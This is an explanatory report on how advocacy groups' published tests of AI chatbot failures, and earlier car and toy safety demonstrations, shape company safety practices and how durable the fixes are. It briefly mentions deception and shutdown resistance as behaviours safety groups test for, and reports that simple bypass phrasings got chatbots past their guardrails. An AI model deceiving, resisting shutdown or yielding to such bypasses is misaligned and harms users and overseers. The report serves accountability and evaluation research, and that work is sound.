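# How advocacy groups' public demonstrations of AI failures change companies' safety practices

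## What a failure demonstration is and how to judge the response

A failure demonstration is a test of a product, published to show the public that the product fails in a way that matters. Consumer groups have long done this with cars and toys, and campaign groups now do it with AI chatbots. A typical case is *Fake Friend* (2025), from the nonprofit Center for Countering Digital Hate. The Center's researchers repeatedly sent prompts about mental health, eating disorders and substance abuse to the model behind ChatGPT, and judged 638 of the 1,200 answers harmful. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, issued a statement about its continuing work on "sensitive situations". It did not directly address the findings, according to PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*.

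Outsiders can't easily see how a product changes after a test like that. The company might block the particular answers that newspapers reported, or it might change how the model behaves around teenagers in distress, and it could issue the same press statement in either case. Telling the two apart requires a retest, which means later running the same or an equivalent test on the same product or its successor.

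### Demonstrations and their neighbours

A viral incident is a failure that spreads through users or the press without an organised test. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a shared system of reporting AI failures, defines a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows a breach of a stated or implied safety policy, whether or not anyone has come to harm. It defines an incident as a real-world event that has already led to harm, loss or a policy violation. A tester posing as a 13-year-old exposes a flaw, whereas a viral failure usually begins with a real user, and sometimes with real harm. A tester also normally has a list of prompts that somebody else can run again, while a screenshot is often all that survives of a viral incident.

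The line between a demonstration and an academic audit is less clear. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) defines an audit as an independent assessment of a named target against stated expectations, with the aim of accountability. Most demonstrations would meet this definition. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a stricter convention, in which a third-party audit is done by an independent party engaged for the job, typically to standards fixed in advance. Scrutiny by nonprofits, journalists and academics does not conventionally count. But *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) traces the social-science audit back to researchers working with communities against discrimination in housing and jobs, so audits have involved campaigning from the start.

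How researchers use the result is probably a better guide than the label. Birhane and colleagues collected 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022 and found that few included demands for concrete change. Some still led to product changes, the best known being an audit of commercial face analysis. Academic auditors may also use criteria set by others. For *Online Harms AI Audit* (2026), McGill University's Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy tested four chatbots against the harm categories of a pending Canadian bill. Campaigners choose their own scenarios, and this draws criticism. Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence*, on a March 2026 test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN, called the findings eyebrow-raising but apparently limited in scope and statistical rigour.

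A lawsuit differs from a demonstration because a court can compel a change. A government test comes from an official body. Gliha and Freeman (2026) reported in *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* that the US Government Accountability Office got past the safeguards of four major AI platforms and obtained plans for attacking an electrical grid. That result looks just like a campaigner's demonstration, but the office is not campaigning for anything.

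Companies also test their own models. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) lists evaluations before release, a network of outside testers who try to provoke failures, and system cards (documents published with a model that report its safety tests and their results). The company chooses the tests and decides how much to publish. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) observe in *Can AI be Auditable?* that organisations rarely share the results of internal audits with outsiders, which is one reason outsiders run their own.

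### Who makes demonstrations, and what they want

A demonstration is advocacy-led when the group that runs or commissions it also campaigns to change company conduct or law. The Center for Countering Digital Hate qualifies because it describes its method as "innovative research, public campaigns and policy advocacy". Its petition, *AI companies must stop putting people at risk*, presents the test results beside a box for the reader's email address.

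Common Sense Media, which rates media and technology for families, is less clear-cut. Its *How we conduct AI risk assessments* describes the work as independent, third-party evaluation, and the page of its testing arm, *Youth AI Safety Institute*, discloses money from industry as well as philanthropy. Fried (2026), in *Not safe for kids*, calls the organization an advocacy group. Both descriptions seem right. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, from October 2026, tests the product with more than 4,000 prompts, then calls for OpenAI to pause marketing it and keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it is safe for them.

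Other kinds of groups also run these demonstrations. For *OpenAI's Sora 2 exposes teens to violent, racist and harmful content*, researchers at Ekō, a corporate accountability group, opened teen accounts on OpenAI's video app. Civil-liberties organisations such as the American Civil Liberties Union examine face recognition and welfare algorithms, often with a court case in mind. Consumer groups mostly want a product fixed or withdrawn from sale. AI safety organisations tend to test for behaviours such as deception or resistance to being shut down, and their findings are meant more for developers and lawmakers than for consumers.

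These aims matter in judging a response because a company can satisfy a group without improving its model. If OpenAI had barred under-18s from ChatGPT, Common Sense Media would have got what it asked for, but the model would still have given the same answers to a teenager who lied about her age. A company can also improve its model without satisfying the group. *Fake Friend* asked OpenAI to enforce its own policies and asked lawmakers to bring chatbots under online safety laws, so better answers would meet only half of its requests.

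### What companies do in response

Sometimes nothing. In September 2025 researchers at the Center posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and reported 20 harmful ChatGPT answers, one by one, through OpenAI's form for European users. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* records a single reply in two weeks, with no indication of which report it concerned. Above silence, the possible responses run roughly in this order of depth:

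1. A statement or a denial. OpenAI's reply to *Fake Friend* was a statement. Its reply to Common Sense Media a year later was closer to a denial: it disputed the test method, according to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026), a blog post relaying a TechCrunch story.
2. Blocking one output. The company adds a filter or an instruction that stops the answer shown. If close variants of the failure still get through, this is a narrow patch.
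3. Suspending a product or a customer. The chatbot service Chub AI blocked or withdrew its service in Australia after eSafety, the country's online safety regulator, raised its duties to children. Legal notices did that, not a demonstration, but the step is the same one. A model developer can also cut off a business customer, such as a toy maker that builds on its model.
4. Changing the model, usually by further training, so that its behaviour shifts over a whole range of prompts.
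5. Adopting a standing test, which the company or an outside body runs on every new version or product as a matter of routine. KORA, a child-safety benchmark that Herlin describes in *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety*, could become one from the outside if its makers keep running it on new models.
6. Accepting an outside rule. After investigations by the news organisations ProPublica and The Markup, a settlement with the US Department of Justice required Facebook to stop using a particular audience-selection tool for housing advertisements, as Birhane and colleagues recount.

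Depth here means how much the company has committed itself to future conduct, which is not quite the same as how much good the response does. A suspension stops every failure of the product while it is in force, but that may be only a week. A standing test prevents no failures if nobody delays a release over a bad score. Birhane and colleagues considered a similar list of outcomes (voluntary company action, recalls, redesigns, bans) and judged that AI audits of any kind fairly seldom produce them.

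### Four measures of a response

An improvement is durable if the fall in failures persists in later tests, with new wording and in new product versions. Four measures each cover part of this definition by varying one condition while holding others constant.

| Measure | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | The test and the product | The date |
| Reach | The product | The wording, or the length of the conversation |
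| Carry-over | The test and the company | The version, or the product |
| Spread | The test | The company |

Persistence is the simplest to measure, and checking it reveals more problems than one might expect. Raji and colleagues point out that repeated audits showed Facebook's job and housing advertisements still discriminated after the company had said they would stop. They also cite a study of 205 English hospitals, which patients rated as cleaner during inspection periods. Similarly, a pass may mean very little when a chatbot is retested with prompts that the company has already read in the newspaper. A hosted chatbot can also change while keeping the same name, so persistence and carry-over can't always be separated in practice.

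Testing a fix's reach can reveal that it is only a narrow patch. In the Center's November 2026 test of ChatGPT with simulated child users, 41% of answers were harmful, and simple bypass techniques raised the figure to 82%, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026). In the Dublin test, the words "This is for a presentation" were sometimes enough of a bypass. Common Sense Media (2025) found that several chatbots gave appropriate, scripted-sounding replies to a single clear prompt about mental health, then got much worse as the conversation went on. A determined tester can get past nearly any guardrail (a measure meant to keep a model from giving harmful output, whether in its training, its instructions or a filter), so a reach test is most informative when the testers decide beforehand how hard they will try.

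Carry-over at OpenAI has been mixed. Common Sense Media (2025) reported in October that ChatGPT's guardrails had improved, but that Sora, the company's new video product, lacked similarly robust ones. The group also tested ChatGPT before and after OpenAI launched its teen version in August 2026. The chatbot still refused explicit sexual roleplay, but some other protections had got worse. Robbie Torney, who runs the group's AI programmes, says in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Dupré, 2026) that on the points parents would care about, the new version "isn't actually acting that differently" from the old.

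Measuring spread requires running the same test on many companies' products. The Center and CNN did this in March 2026, testing ten chatbots with users who seemed to be planning violence. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that Perplexity's chatbot assisted in 100% of responses and Meta's in 97%, while Anthropic's Claude actively discouraged the user in 76%. A single round like this shows how common a failure is, but it would take a second round to show whether a fix at one company spreads to the others. Fixes may not spread easily, since Longpre and colleagues found that organisations receiving reports of a flaw do not by default pass them on, even when the flaw affects many companies' systems.

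None of the four measures depends on why the company acted, so it would be a mistake to mark a fix down because bad publicity prompted it. A reactive change can be durable. For example, a company embarrassed into acting may write a standing test that is still running three years later. A change that nobody forced can also turn out badly. OpenAI released GPT-5 with a new safety method meant to replace flat refusals, but MLex's *OpenAI's latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO's research says* (2025) reports that the model gave more harmful answers than its predecessor in the Center's tests.

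### Working out what caused a change

Nearly every demonstration raises an attribution problem. Lawsuits, bills, press coverage and ordinary model upgrades tend to arrive around the same time, so it is hard to tell what caused an improvement. Suppose ChatGPT's answers to teenagers improve in the spring of 2027. Common Sense Media published its assessment in October 2026. Oregon sued OpenAI in mid-November, alleging that it had endangered children and misled parents, and the Center's latest test came out the following week. Any of these could be the cause, or none, because OpenAI will presumably have upgraded its models by then.

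The causes also influence each other. The Center says that its *Fake Friend* research is helping Oregon's lawsuit. If so, the demonstration deserves some of the credit for any change the lawsuit brings about, but not all of it. The order of events sometimes helps to separate causes. The hiring-software company HireVue commissioned an audit of its assessments and later said it would stop analysing applicants' faces. But according to Birhane and colleagues, the announcement came only after a privacy group had complained to the US Federal Trade Commission, so the audit can't be assumed to have caused the change. Model upgrades are harder to interpret. Google and OpenAI answered the March 2026 test by pointing to newer models, according to International Business Times UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*. Those models might contain a fix that the test prompted, or the companies might simply have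 been due to release them anyway.

A comparison group of similar products or firms that the demonstration did not expose helps estimate what would have happened anyway. Suppose a campaign group tests a homework chatbot with 100 prompts in March, gets 60 harmful answers and publishes the result. In September the same prompts produce 25, and the group takes credit for the 35-point fall. Over the same months, a university lab has run the same prompts, without announcing it, on three similar chatbots that the report never named, and their average fell from 58 to 38. Twenty of the 35 points therefore appear to reflect industry-wide change, which leaves 15 for the demonstration. With so few prompts, the margin of error is also about 15 points either way, so even the 15-point estimate is uncertain.

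The subtraction assumes that all four products would have changed by the same amount without the demonstration. It also assumes that the three unnamed companies did not fix their own chatbots in response to the report. If they did, the demonstration's effect was larger than the 15 points the comparison shows.

### What gets published

Campaign groups exist to draw attention to problems, so they tend to give failures more prominence than improvements. Common Sense Media's October 2025 press release put the risks ChatGPT and Sora pose to teenagers in the headline and the improvement in ChatGPT's guardrails in the line below. A month later, Common Sense Media (2025) called chatbots unsafe for teen mental health support and mentioned in passing that they now handled explicit talk of suicide and self-harm better. Still, the group did report both improvements, and the March 2026 test identified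 the best performer as well as the worst. If a group tested a product, found little wrong and published nothing, there would be no public record of the test.

Selection also affects which products get tested. If a group screens several chatbots and publicises the one that did worst, that score is probably partly bad luck, and the next run will tend to look better even if the company has done nothing. Repeating the test before publication would give a fairer starting point. Where testers follow up complaints, what they test depends on who complains, and Raji and colleagues cite evidence that residents of poorer and minority neighbourhoods are less likely to report problems with their streets to the city.

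Published retests probably make fixes look shorter-lived than they are, because retests mostly get coverage when they find the old failure still there. But many demonstrations are never retested, and the last public statement may then be the company's own announcement that it has dealt with the problem, which can make a fix look more durable than it is. It's not obvious which of these biases is larger overall.

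## Case histories from consumer protection: cars and toys

Consumer groups have a much longer record with cars and toys than with chatbots, so researchers can check what became of a company's response ten or forty years later. A car maker can't alter the cars it has sold without recalling them, whereas OpenAI can change ChatGPT overnight and change it back a week later. A repair to a car's design therefore tends to last as long as the design does. It is harder to establish how far the repair reached and whether the demonstration caused it.

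### Nader, General Motors and the Corvair

In November 1965 the lawyer Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, a book about car makers' resistance to safety features. In the first chapter he attacked the Corvair, a rear-engined compact from General Motors (GM), arguing that the rear suspension of the 1960–63 models was badly engineered. Critics said the wheels could tuck under the car in a turn, which made skids and rollovers more likely. Nader relied on lawsuits and on reports from engineers and test drivers, and ran no tests himself.

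The political process began before the book was published. The Levin Center's *Abraham Ribicoff and the Traffic Safety Hearings* (2022) dates the first Senate hearing to March 1965, eight months before publication, and Nader was an unpaid consultant to the subcommittee that held it. The book sold modestly until another hearing, a year after the first, revealed that GM had hired private detectives to follow him. Time's *The Spies Who Were Caught Cold* quotes their instructions, which covered his politics, his friends and "his women, boys, etc., drinking, dope, jobs". The detectives questioned almost 60 friends and relatives on the pretext of a job check, and followed Nader into the Senate Office Building, where guards threw them out. GM's president, James Roche, apologised to the senators and, according to Time, promised that the company would not investigate its critics in future.

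Nader sued anyway, and New York's highest court let the privacy claim proceed. But in *Nader v. General Motors Corp*, Chief Judge Fuld (1970) held that at most two of the alleged acts, wiretapping and overzealous surveillance, could count as invasions of privacy. GM settled that year for $425,000 without admitting guilt, and Time reported that Nader would spend the money on monitoring GM.

By then Congress had passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, by 76 to 0 in the Senate and 365 to 0 in the House. President Johnson signed it in September 1966. It directed the government to set safety standards, banned the sale of new cars that did not meet them, gave inspectors access to factories and made manufacturers tell owners about defects. The first standards required shoulder belts, dual brakes and collapsible steering columns. Johnson had proposed a weaker bill in 1965 that allowed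 six years for standards, so some kind of law was probably coming without Nader. The detectives General Motors hired to investigate him may well have done more to get the stronger version passed than anything he wrote about the Corvair.

The standards have lasted sixty years because they are law and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) enforces them. NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* estimates that they prevented more than 860,000 deaths between 1968 and 2019. The Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group that Nader helped to found, estimated that the legal changes saved more than 3.5 million lives between 1966 and 2014. To reach that figure, the Center credited those changes with an 80% reduction in road deaths, though roads, emergency medicine and drinking habits changed too. NHTSA's estimate is more believable, though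 the agency was assessing its own rules.

Chevrolet, the GM division that built the Corvair, improved the car's rear suspension for 1964 and, according to Autos.ca, properly fixed the handling in a complete redesign for 1965. The new Corvairs on sale when Nader's book appeared no longer had the fault it described, so he can't take credit for the repair. Motoring journalists had complained about the car since 1960, and more than 100 lawsuits over it predate the book. Even so, Time reported in 1966 that sales had halved in a year, partly because of the publicity. Production ended in 1969.

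In September 1970 Nader wrote to the Secretary of Transportation that probably 600,000 of the older Corvairs were still on the road, and that GM had suppressed films of test cars rolling over at 26 to 30 mph. NHTSA reviewed GM's files, then ran a 1963 Corvair, a later Corvair and four other makes of car through a series of manoeuvres. NHTSA's *Evaluation of the 1960-1963 Corvair Handling and Stability* (1972) concluded that the car had no abnormal tendency to go out of control or roll over. Its steering changed character in hard cornering, at a sideways force of 0.4 to 0.5 g, but the agency reckoned that ordinary drivers rarely exceed 0.3 g. In Utah accident records, adjusted for drivers' ages, rollover was the main cause of damage in 9.1% of Corvair accidents, compared with 9.2% for other light American cars and 21.4% for Volkswagens and Renaults.

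This does not refute Nader, though car enthusiasts often treat it as if it did. A second accident study that NHTSA cited put rollovers without a prior collision at 14.8% for the Corvair and 10.9% for light American cars. The agency called the Corvair's rate "slightly higher", though it was higher by more than a third. NHTSA also conceded that nobody had validated its test manoeuvres or compared them with real driving. And it tested every car fully loaded, which probably hid the fault, argues *Reconsidering the 1972 NHTSA Report on the Corvair*, an article on the car-history site Ate Up With Motor. A heavy load compresses the Corvair's rear springs and tilts the wheels to a safer angle. In 1960 the racing driver Jerry Titus had cured the same sudden loss of grip by laying about 170 pounds of sandbags behind the driver's seat. One of Nader's associates had asked NHTSA to include tests with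 a full load, but the agency ran only those, so it never tested a Corvair carrying just the driver, which is how people often drove them.

Retesting a chatbot with single questions, when the original failures came late in long conversations, would be the same mistake.

NHTSA's conclusion meant that the 1960–63 cars were not recalled over their handling. In 1972 the agency acknowledged that there was still no federal standard for handling of any kind. Much of the 1966 law's early benefit came from protecting people once a crash had begun. This famous demonstration therefore led to lasting improvements, but largely in crash protection rather than in handling, its central example.

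### The small-overlap crash test

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, cannot ban cars, but it publishes ratings and gives awards, which manufacturers use in advertising. In 2012 it added a test in which only the front corner on the driver's side, a quarter of the car's width, hits a barrier at 40 mph. Such a crash largely bypasses the main energy-absorbing structure at the front. Many cars did badly, and manufacturers responded. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that 13 manufacturers made structural changes to 97 vehicles, nearly three-quarters of which then earned the top rating of "good".

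The institute then repeated the crash test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs, all of which had a good rating on the driver's side.

| Vehicle | Do both sides look alike under the bumper cover? | Passenger-side result |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Yes | Good |
| 2015 Buick Encore | Yes | Acceptable |
| 2015 Honda CR-V | Yes | Acceptable |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Yes | Acceptable |
| 2014 Subaru Forester | Yes | Marginal |
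| 2014 Nissan Rogue | No | Marginal |
| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | No | Poor |

In IIHS crash tests, the barrier pushed 13 inches further into the RAV4 on the passenger's side than on the driver's, and the door came open. On the Rogue, the pillar that carries the door hinges tore off. The Forester and the CX-5 looked the same on both sides but were not. IIHS engineers thought the makers had probably used stronger or slightly thicker metal on one side only, a difference that could be detected in a crash test but not by inspecting the structure.

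This is a clear case of a narrow patch, but it would be unfair to call it cheating, because the institute's research chief, David Zuby, said that IIHS had encouraged manufacturers to start with the driver's side if that let them improve more vehicles quickly. Every car has a driver, and many carry nobody else. Still, more than 1,600 front-seat passengers died in frontal crashes in 2014, and reinforcing the passenger side too could have helped some of them.

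IIHS also crashed the RAV4 and the CR-V on the passenger's side in an older test, which involves 40% of the car's width, and both did well. The institute explained that countries where people drive on the left also run that test, with the driver on the other side of the car, so a maker that sells worldwide has to strengthen both sides. Only IIHS ran the small-overlap test, which hit one side, and the same companies strengthened only that side of the same cars for it. For chatbots, this would suggest that several groups testing the same failure in different ways should get a broader fix than one group with a fixed list of prompts, though a car's structure is very different from a language model.

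Passenger-side ratings followed in 2017. According to The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* (2017), none of the midsize cars in the first round had a structure rated marginal or poor, and the main remaining weakness was how well airbags and belts protected the passenger's head. From 2018, a car needed a good or acceptable passenger-side score for the institute's highest award. That spring FenderBender (2018), a trade magazine for repair shops, reported that five of seven small SUVs had earned a good rating, compared with one of seven two years before. The samples were not matched, and manufacturers had known since June 2016 that a rating might be coming, but so large a change is hard to attribute to the choice of cars.

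About five years passed between the first test and the first official check on the other side of the car. The improvement has lasted since then because the institute keeps running the test, and a maker whose cars get worse loses an award that its competitors have. The older 40% test shows how long such improvements can last. By 2016, most models had scored well on it for over a decade, and no vehicle had earned less than a good rating in four years. In 2022, the institute added a second dummy in the back seat for that test, and only two of the first 15 small SUVs it tried got a good rating. Makers had kept up the protection that the earlier version of the test measured, but had not extended it to the back seat, which that version left empty.

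### The Suzuki Samurai

*Consumer Reports*, the magazine of the nonprofit Consumers Union, rated the Suzuki Samurai "not acceptable" in 1988. The Samurai was a light off-road vehicle, and in the magazine's test, a sudden swerve as if to avoid an obstacle, it tipped up onto two wheels. Consumers Union asked NHTSA to order a recall. The agency refused later that year. It found the Samurai's rollover record similar to that of comparable vehicles, and objected that the magazine's test had no established link to real crashes. (NHTSA had made much the same admission about its own manoeuvres in the Corvair report.)

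American buyers turned away from the Samurai without waiting for the agency. Sales dropped from roughly 80,000 in 1987 to around 5,000 in 1989, and Suzuki stopped selling the model in the United States in 1995. The company sued in 1996, after the magazine mentioned the old test in an anniversary issue.

The main dispute was over how the testers had made the Samurai tip. The car had gone through the magazine's usual course many times without tipping. Staff then laid out a modified course with a sharper turn, and the car tipped on that one. Suzuki also had evidence that a senior editor had told the testers that if they couldn't find someone to roll the car, he would. The magazine argued that the new course was closer to a real emergency and that rival vehicles had stayed upright on it. A trial judge dismissed the case in 2000, but a divided appeals court revived it in 2002, ruling that a jury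 could reasonably find that the magazine had rigged the test. The two sides settled in July 2004. Neither paid the other, and the magazine retracted nothing, but it agreed to state that it had never meant that the Samurai rolls over easily in routine driving.

The testers may not have been wrong to change the course. A tester who suspects a fault will naturally vary the conditions until it appears, as people do when they look for ways around a chatbot's guardrails. But readers who learn about the run that failed and not about the runs that passed can't judge how hard it was to produce the failure. If a campaign group tries forty wordings of a request and publishes only the three that worked, the company can fairly make the same complaint. The group can avoid this by publishing the results of all forty.

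The demonstration nearly ended the Samurai's American sales but did not establish that the vehicle was worse than its rivals. It also set no rule for later vehicles. Congress ordered NHTSA in 2000 to develop a driving test for rollover, and the agency began publishing rollover ratings in 2001, but the immediate reason was a series of deaths in Ford Explorers with failing Firestone tyres. Consumers Union had argued for such a test for more than a decade and probably deserves some of the credit, though there is no good way to determine how much.

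### Two demonstrations that went wrong

In November 1992 the NBC programme *Dateline* broadcast a 15-minute segment on GM pickup trucks whose fuel tanks sat outside the frame. It showed a crash in which a truck caught fire. Acting on a tip, GM hired detectives, who searched 22 junkyards for the test vehicles. According to Time's *Where NBC Went Wrong*, NBC did not tell viewers that its consultants had set off miniature rockets under the truck just before impact, and an X-ray of the tank showed no rupture, although NBC had reported one.

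GM sued NBC on a Monday in February 1993, and the network apologised on air the next evening. According to the Los Angeles Times' *NBC Admits It Rigged Crash, Settles GM Suit*, NBC also announced that "unscientific demonstrations" would have no place in its hard news stories. NBC paid GM $2 million for the cost of the investigation, and the president of NBC News resigned within weeks. Pew Research Center's *NBC’s Believability Burned* (1993) found that public trust in NBC's news had fallen.

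None of this meant the trucks were safe. The media lawyer James Goodale points out in *The Libel Suit That Never Was* that only a week before GM's press conference, a Georgia jury had awarded $105.2 million to the family of a teenager who died in one of the trucks, though an appeals court later overturned the verdict. Within days of the award, GM went from being seen as the culprit to being seen as the victim. In *The Inside Edition of ‘GM v. NBC’*, Goodale (1993) used NBC's own inquiry to argue that the rockets had not caused the fire. If so, by using them, NBC discredited a demonstration that might otherwise have been sound.

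The government's investigation continued anyway. In October 1994 the Secretary of Transportation announced an initial decision that the trucks, from model years 1970 to 1991, had a safety defect. GM and the department settled less than two months later. Under the terms in NHTSA's *General Motors Pickup Truck Defect Investigation* (1995), the agency closed the case and vacated the initial decision. GM agreed to support a tougher federal standard for fuel systems and to pay for safety projects, including at least $5 million of fire research over two years and nearly $12 million of public education on topics such as seat belts and drunk driving. GM did not recall the trucks. The tougher standard came in 2003 and covers every new car. As with the Corvair, future buyers gained more than existing owners.

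In January 2007, *Consumer Reports* reported that ten of twelve infant car seats had failed its crash tests, some by flying off their bases, in side impacts it described as 38 mph. NHTSA checked the data and found that the test conditions matched a crash at more than 70 mph. When the agency repeated the test at the intended speed, the seats stayed on their bases. The magazine withdrew the article about two weeks after publishing it, traced the mistake to a misunderstanding with the outside laboratory that ran the tests, and brought in independent experts to review the error. Manufacturers did not have to change anything in response to the withdrawn result.

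In early 2008 Evenflo, one of the manufacturers, recalled about a million of its Discovery infant seats after its own tests and NHTSA's showed that the seat could come off its base in a high-speed side impact. The withdrawn article had been wrong about the speed and about most of the seats, but at least one of them had a real weakness. The United States had no side-impact standard for child seats in 2007, and NHTSA didn't issue one until 2022.

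Both errors began with outside contractors, which is some warning to campaign groups that hire a firm to run their prompts, but they were otherwise very different. NBC hid how it had produced the fire, which damaged its reputation. *Consumer Reports* made an honest mistake about a number that others could check, and corrected it in two weeks. It lost some authority, and parents worried needlessly in the meantime. Some may have given up a seat that worked. An AI company can catch an error more easily than GM could, since it can often look up the test conversations in its own logs, whereas GM had to search junkyards for evidence. It can also use a small error to dismiss a large finding, much as GM did.

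### Forty years of toy reports

Nader also encouraged student-funded campaign groups, the Public Interest Research Groups, or PIRGs. Since the mid-1980s their national organisation has published *Trouble in Toyland* every year just before Christmas. Researchers buy toys in ordinary shops, measure small parts, have a laboratory test samples for lead and other toxic chemicals, and name the worst toys in the report. The organisation credits these reports with more than 150 recalls and other regulatory actions.

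The rules on toys have become stricter in that time. A 1994 law required warning labels on toys with small parts, and a 2008 law set tight limits on lead and banned certain phthalates, chemicals that soften plastic. The Consumer Product Safety Commission banned five more phthalates in 2017. PIRG had campaigned on all of these hazards. But the 2008 law came right after a year in which Mattel and other companies recalled millions of toys, many for lead paint, and those recalls probably influenced the law more than PIRG's annual report did.

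The rules have lasted, but compliance is uneven. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), the fortieth edition of the report, covers toys with AI chatbots and also reviews the Commission's violation notices for the first half of the year. The Commission issued 498 notices for toy shipments, including 65 for too much lead in the material, 11 for lead in paint and 48 for phthalates. Where it identified the country of origin, 89% of cases involved China. These notices cover only the shipments that inspectors caught. PIRG's researchers were also able to buy recalled toys again, although selling them is illegal. Recalled products can therefore stay in circulation, and a withdrawn AI model may also stay in use if copies of it are still running in someone else's product.

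It is hard to tell whether children are safer. Murray and colleagues, writing for a campaign group on its fortieth anniversary, say that most experts think toys are safer overall, but concede that "we don't see that in the numbers". American emergency rooms treat at least 150,000 toy-related injuries a year among children aged 14 and under. The count dipped in 2020 and 2021, perhaps because families were avoiding hospitals, and has risen since.

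The figure is a poor measure of the reports' effect, though. It includes misuse and accidents, and scooters account for more of it than any other kind of toy. Choking deaths are so rare by comparison that ending them all would hardly change the total. Lead causes harm over years and sends almost no one to an emergency room. The total could therefore stay flat whether the hazards PIRG tests for became much less common or nothing improved.

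Recall counts are no better as a measure of toy safety. The number of recalls has been about the same for four years, but according to the paper, it depends on how hard the Commission enforces the rules, how many incidents people report and whether companies cooperate, since nearly all recalls are voluntary. An increase might therefore mean more dangerous toys or stricter enforcement. Laboratory tests of toys picked at random from stores each year would settle whether toys are getting safer, by tracking the share that fail. PIRG's researchers look specifically for dangerous toys, which is a sensible way to protect shoppers but can't show what share of all toys are unsafe.

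### The cases that left no history

People still write about the Corvair because Congress passed a law, and about the Samurai because the lawsuit ran for eight years. PIRG alone has named hundreds of toys since the 1980s, and there is no literature on most of those findings. Presumably some makers fixed the toy without announcing it, some dropped it at the end of the season, and some carried on as before. A reader who knows only the famous cases will overestimate how often a demonstration leads to anything. Those cases show that a lasting response is possible and how it came about, but estimating how often one occurs would require a record of every demonstration from some period, including the ones that nobody followed up.

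Advocacy groups probably also made more mistakes than are known, especially about small companies. GM could afford to send detectives to 22 junkyards, and NHTSA had crash sleds to repeat the child-seat test. If PIRG had unfairly named a small toy importer in 1991, the importer would have had neither resource, and newspapers might not have reported its complaint.

Even in the well-documented cases, deciding which pressure changed safety practices is guesswork. The 1966 Act followed Senate hearings, Ralph Nader's book, the revelation that General Motors had hired detectives to investigate him, and 49,000 road deaths in the previous year, all of which added to the pressure for a law. Only the small-overlap crash tests happened to provide a comparison, because IIHS had been testing the driver's side of the same seven cars but not the passenger side.

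## Theories of why companies respond, and why they may respond narrowly

The car makers that strengthened only the driver's side for the small-overlap test did what the test rewarded. Economists and sociologists have several explanations for behaviour like this. Some address why a company responds at all, and others why it might respond only on paper or only on the point tested. Nearly all of this work predates chatbots, so applying it to OpenAI or Meta takes some guesswork.

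### Private politics

The Stanford economist David Baron uses the term private politics for conflicts that people try to settle without legislation or the courts. *Private Politics* (Baron, 2003) models four parts of such a conflict: an activist and a company competing for public support, consumers deciding whether to join a boycott, the two sides bargaining to end it, and the arrangement they follow afterwards. The activist's bargaining power comes from the harm it can do to the company. A demonstration of an AI failure belongs mostly to the first part, because the group publishes its results and the company disputes them, but a boycott need not follow.

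Activists look for a simple, morally compelling issue and a company whose customers can easily switch to a competitor, according to *Going Head to Head* (Baron, 2003). Multinationals are exposed because a campaign in one country can hurt them in another, while companies that sell to other businesses are safer. The tests of chatbots fit this pattern fairly well. Perplexity's and Meta's chatbots did worst in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's March 2026 test, but the group tested ChatGPT in November. But a group that cared only about how many children were at risk might also have picked ChatGPT, because so many people use it.

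A company that supplies models to toy makers probably attracts less attention than the toy's brand, but its business customers can still put pressure on it. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) argue in *AI Governance through Markets* that insurance, audits, procurement standards and investors' due diligence can give AI companies a financial reason to reduce risk, although they don't claim that market forces alone would protect the public. A demonstration could presumably give a supplier such a reason if an insurer or corporate buyer read about it.

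Baron's best-known case is the Brent Spar, an oil storage platform that Shell UK planned to sink in deep water. Greenpeace activists occupied it in 1995, with journalists on board. German motorists boycotted Shell, whose sales there fell by 20 to 30%, and the company gave in that June. Soon afterwards, an article in *Nature* concluded that sinking the platform would probably have done minimal environmental harm. Greenpeace apologised for estimating that the platform held 5,000 tons of oil sludge, when Shell's figure was about 100. Shell kept to its decision anyway, though it may have been a mistake. A chatbot company under similar pressure over self-harm could make its model refuse to discuss the subject at all, which would prevent embarrassing answers but leave some teenagers without help.

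McDonald's made a narrow concession to campaigners before making a broad one. By 1990 they had persuaded it to replace its polystyrene sandwich box with paper. The company then formed a joint task force with Environmental Defense, a campaign group whose staff toured its suppliers and spent a day working in a restaurant. The staff found that 79% of restaurant waste came from behind the counter, where customers didn't see it. The task force proposed 40 steps to cut solid waste by 80%.

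*The Industrial Organization of Private Politics* (Baron 2012) models this division of labour. In the model, confrontational activists campaign against firms that care only about profit, while cooperative activists work with socially responsible ones. The threat of a campaign also makes the cooperative group more attractive to firms. If AI companies behave the same way, the deeper changes will tend to come through a group that the company has agreed to work with, though a hostile report may be the reason it agreed.

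The prospect of regulation changes why companies respond to activists. In *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, Egorov and Harstad model a firm, its activists and a possible regulator. Without a regulator, activists keep up a costly boycott to make the firm regulate itself. With one, the firm regulates itself to pre-empt official rules, and activists boycott to make those rules more likely. AI companies in the United States are closer to the second situation, since bills are pending and Oregon is suing OpenAI. A company in that position needs to satisfy legislators, and a visible but shallow fix might be enough.

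Demonstrations may affect companies that nobody tests. Baron compares private politics to the American president's veto, which matters even when the president seldom uses it, because Congress changes bills in advance to avoid it. If AI companies fix problems to avoid becoming the next target, counting campaigns and concessions will understate what campaigners achieve.

### Reputation and the press

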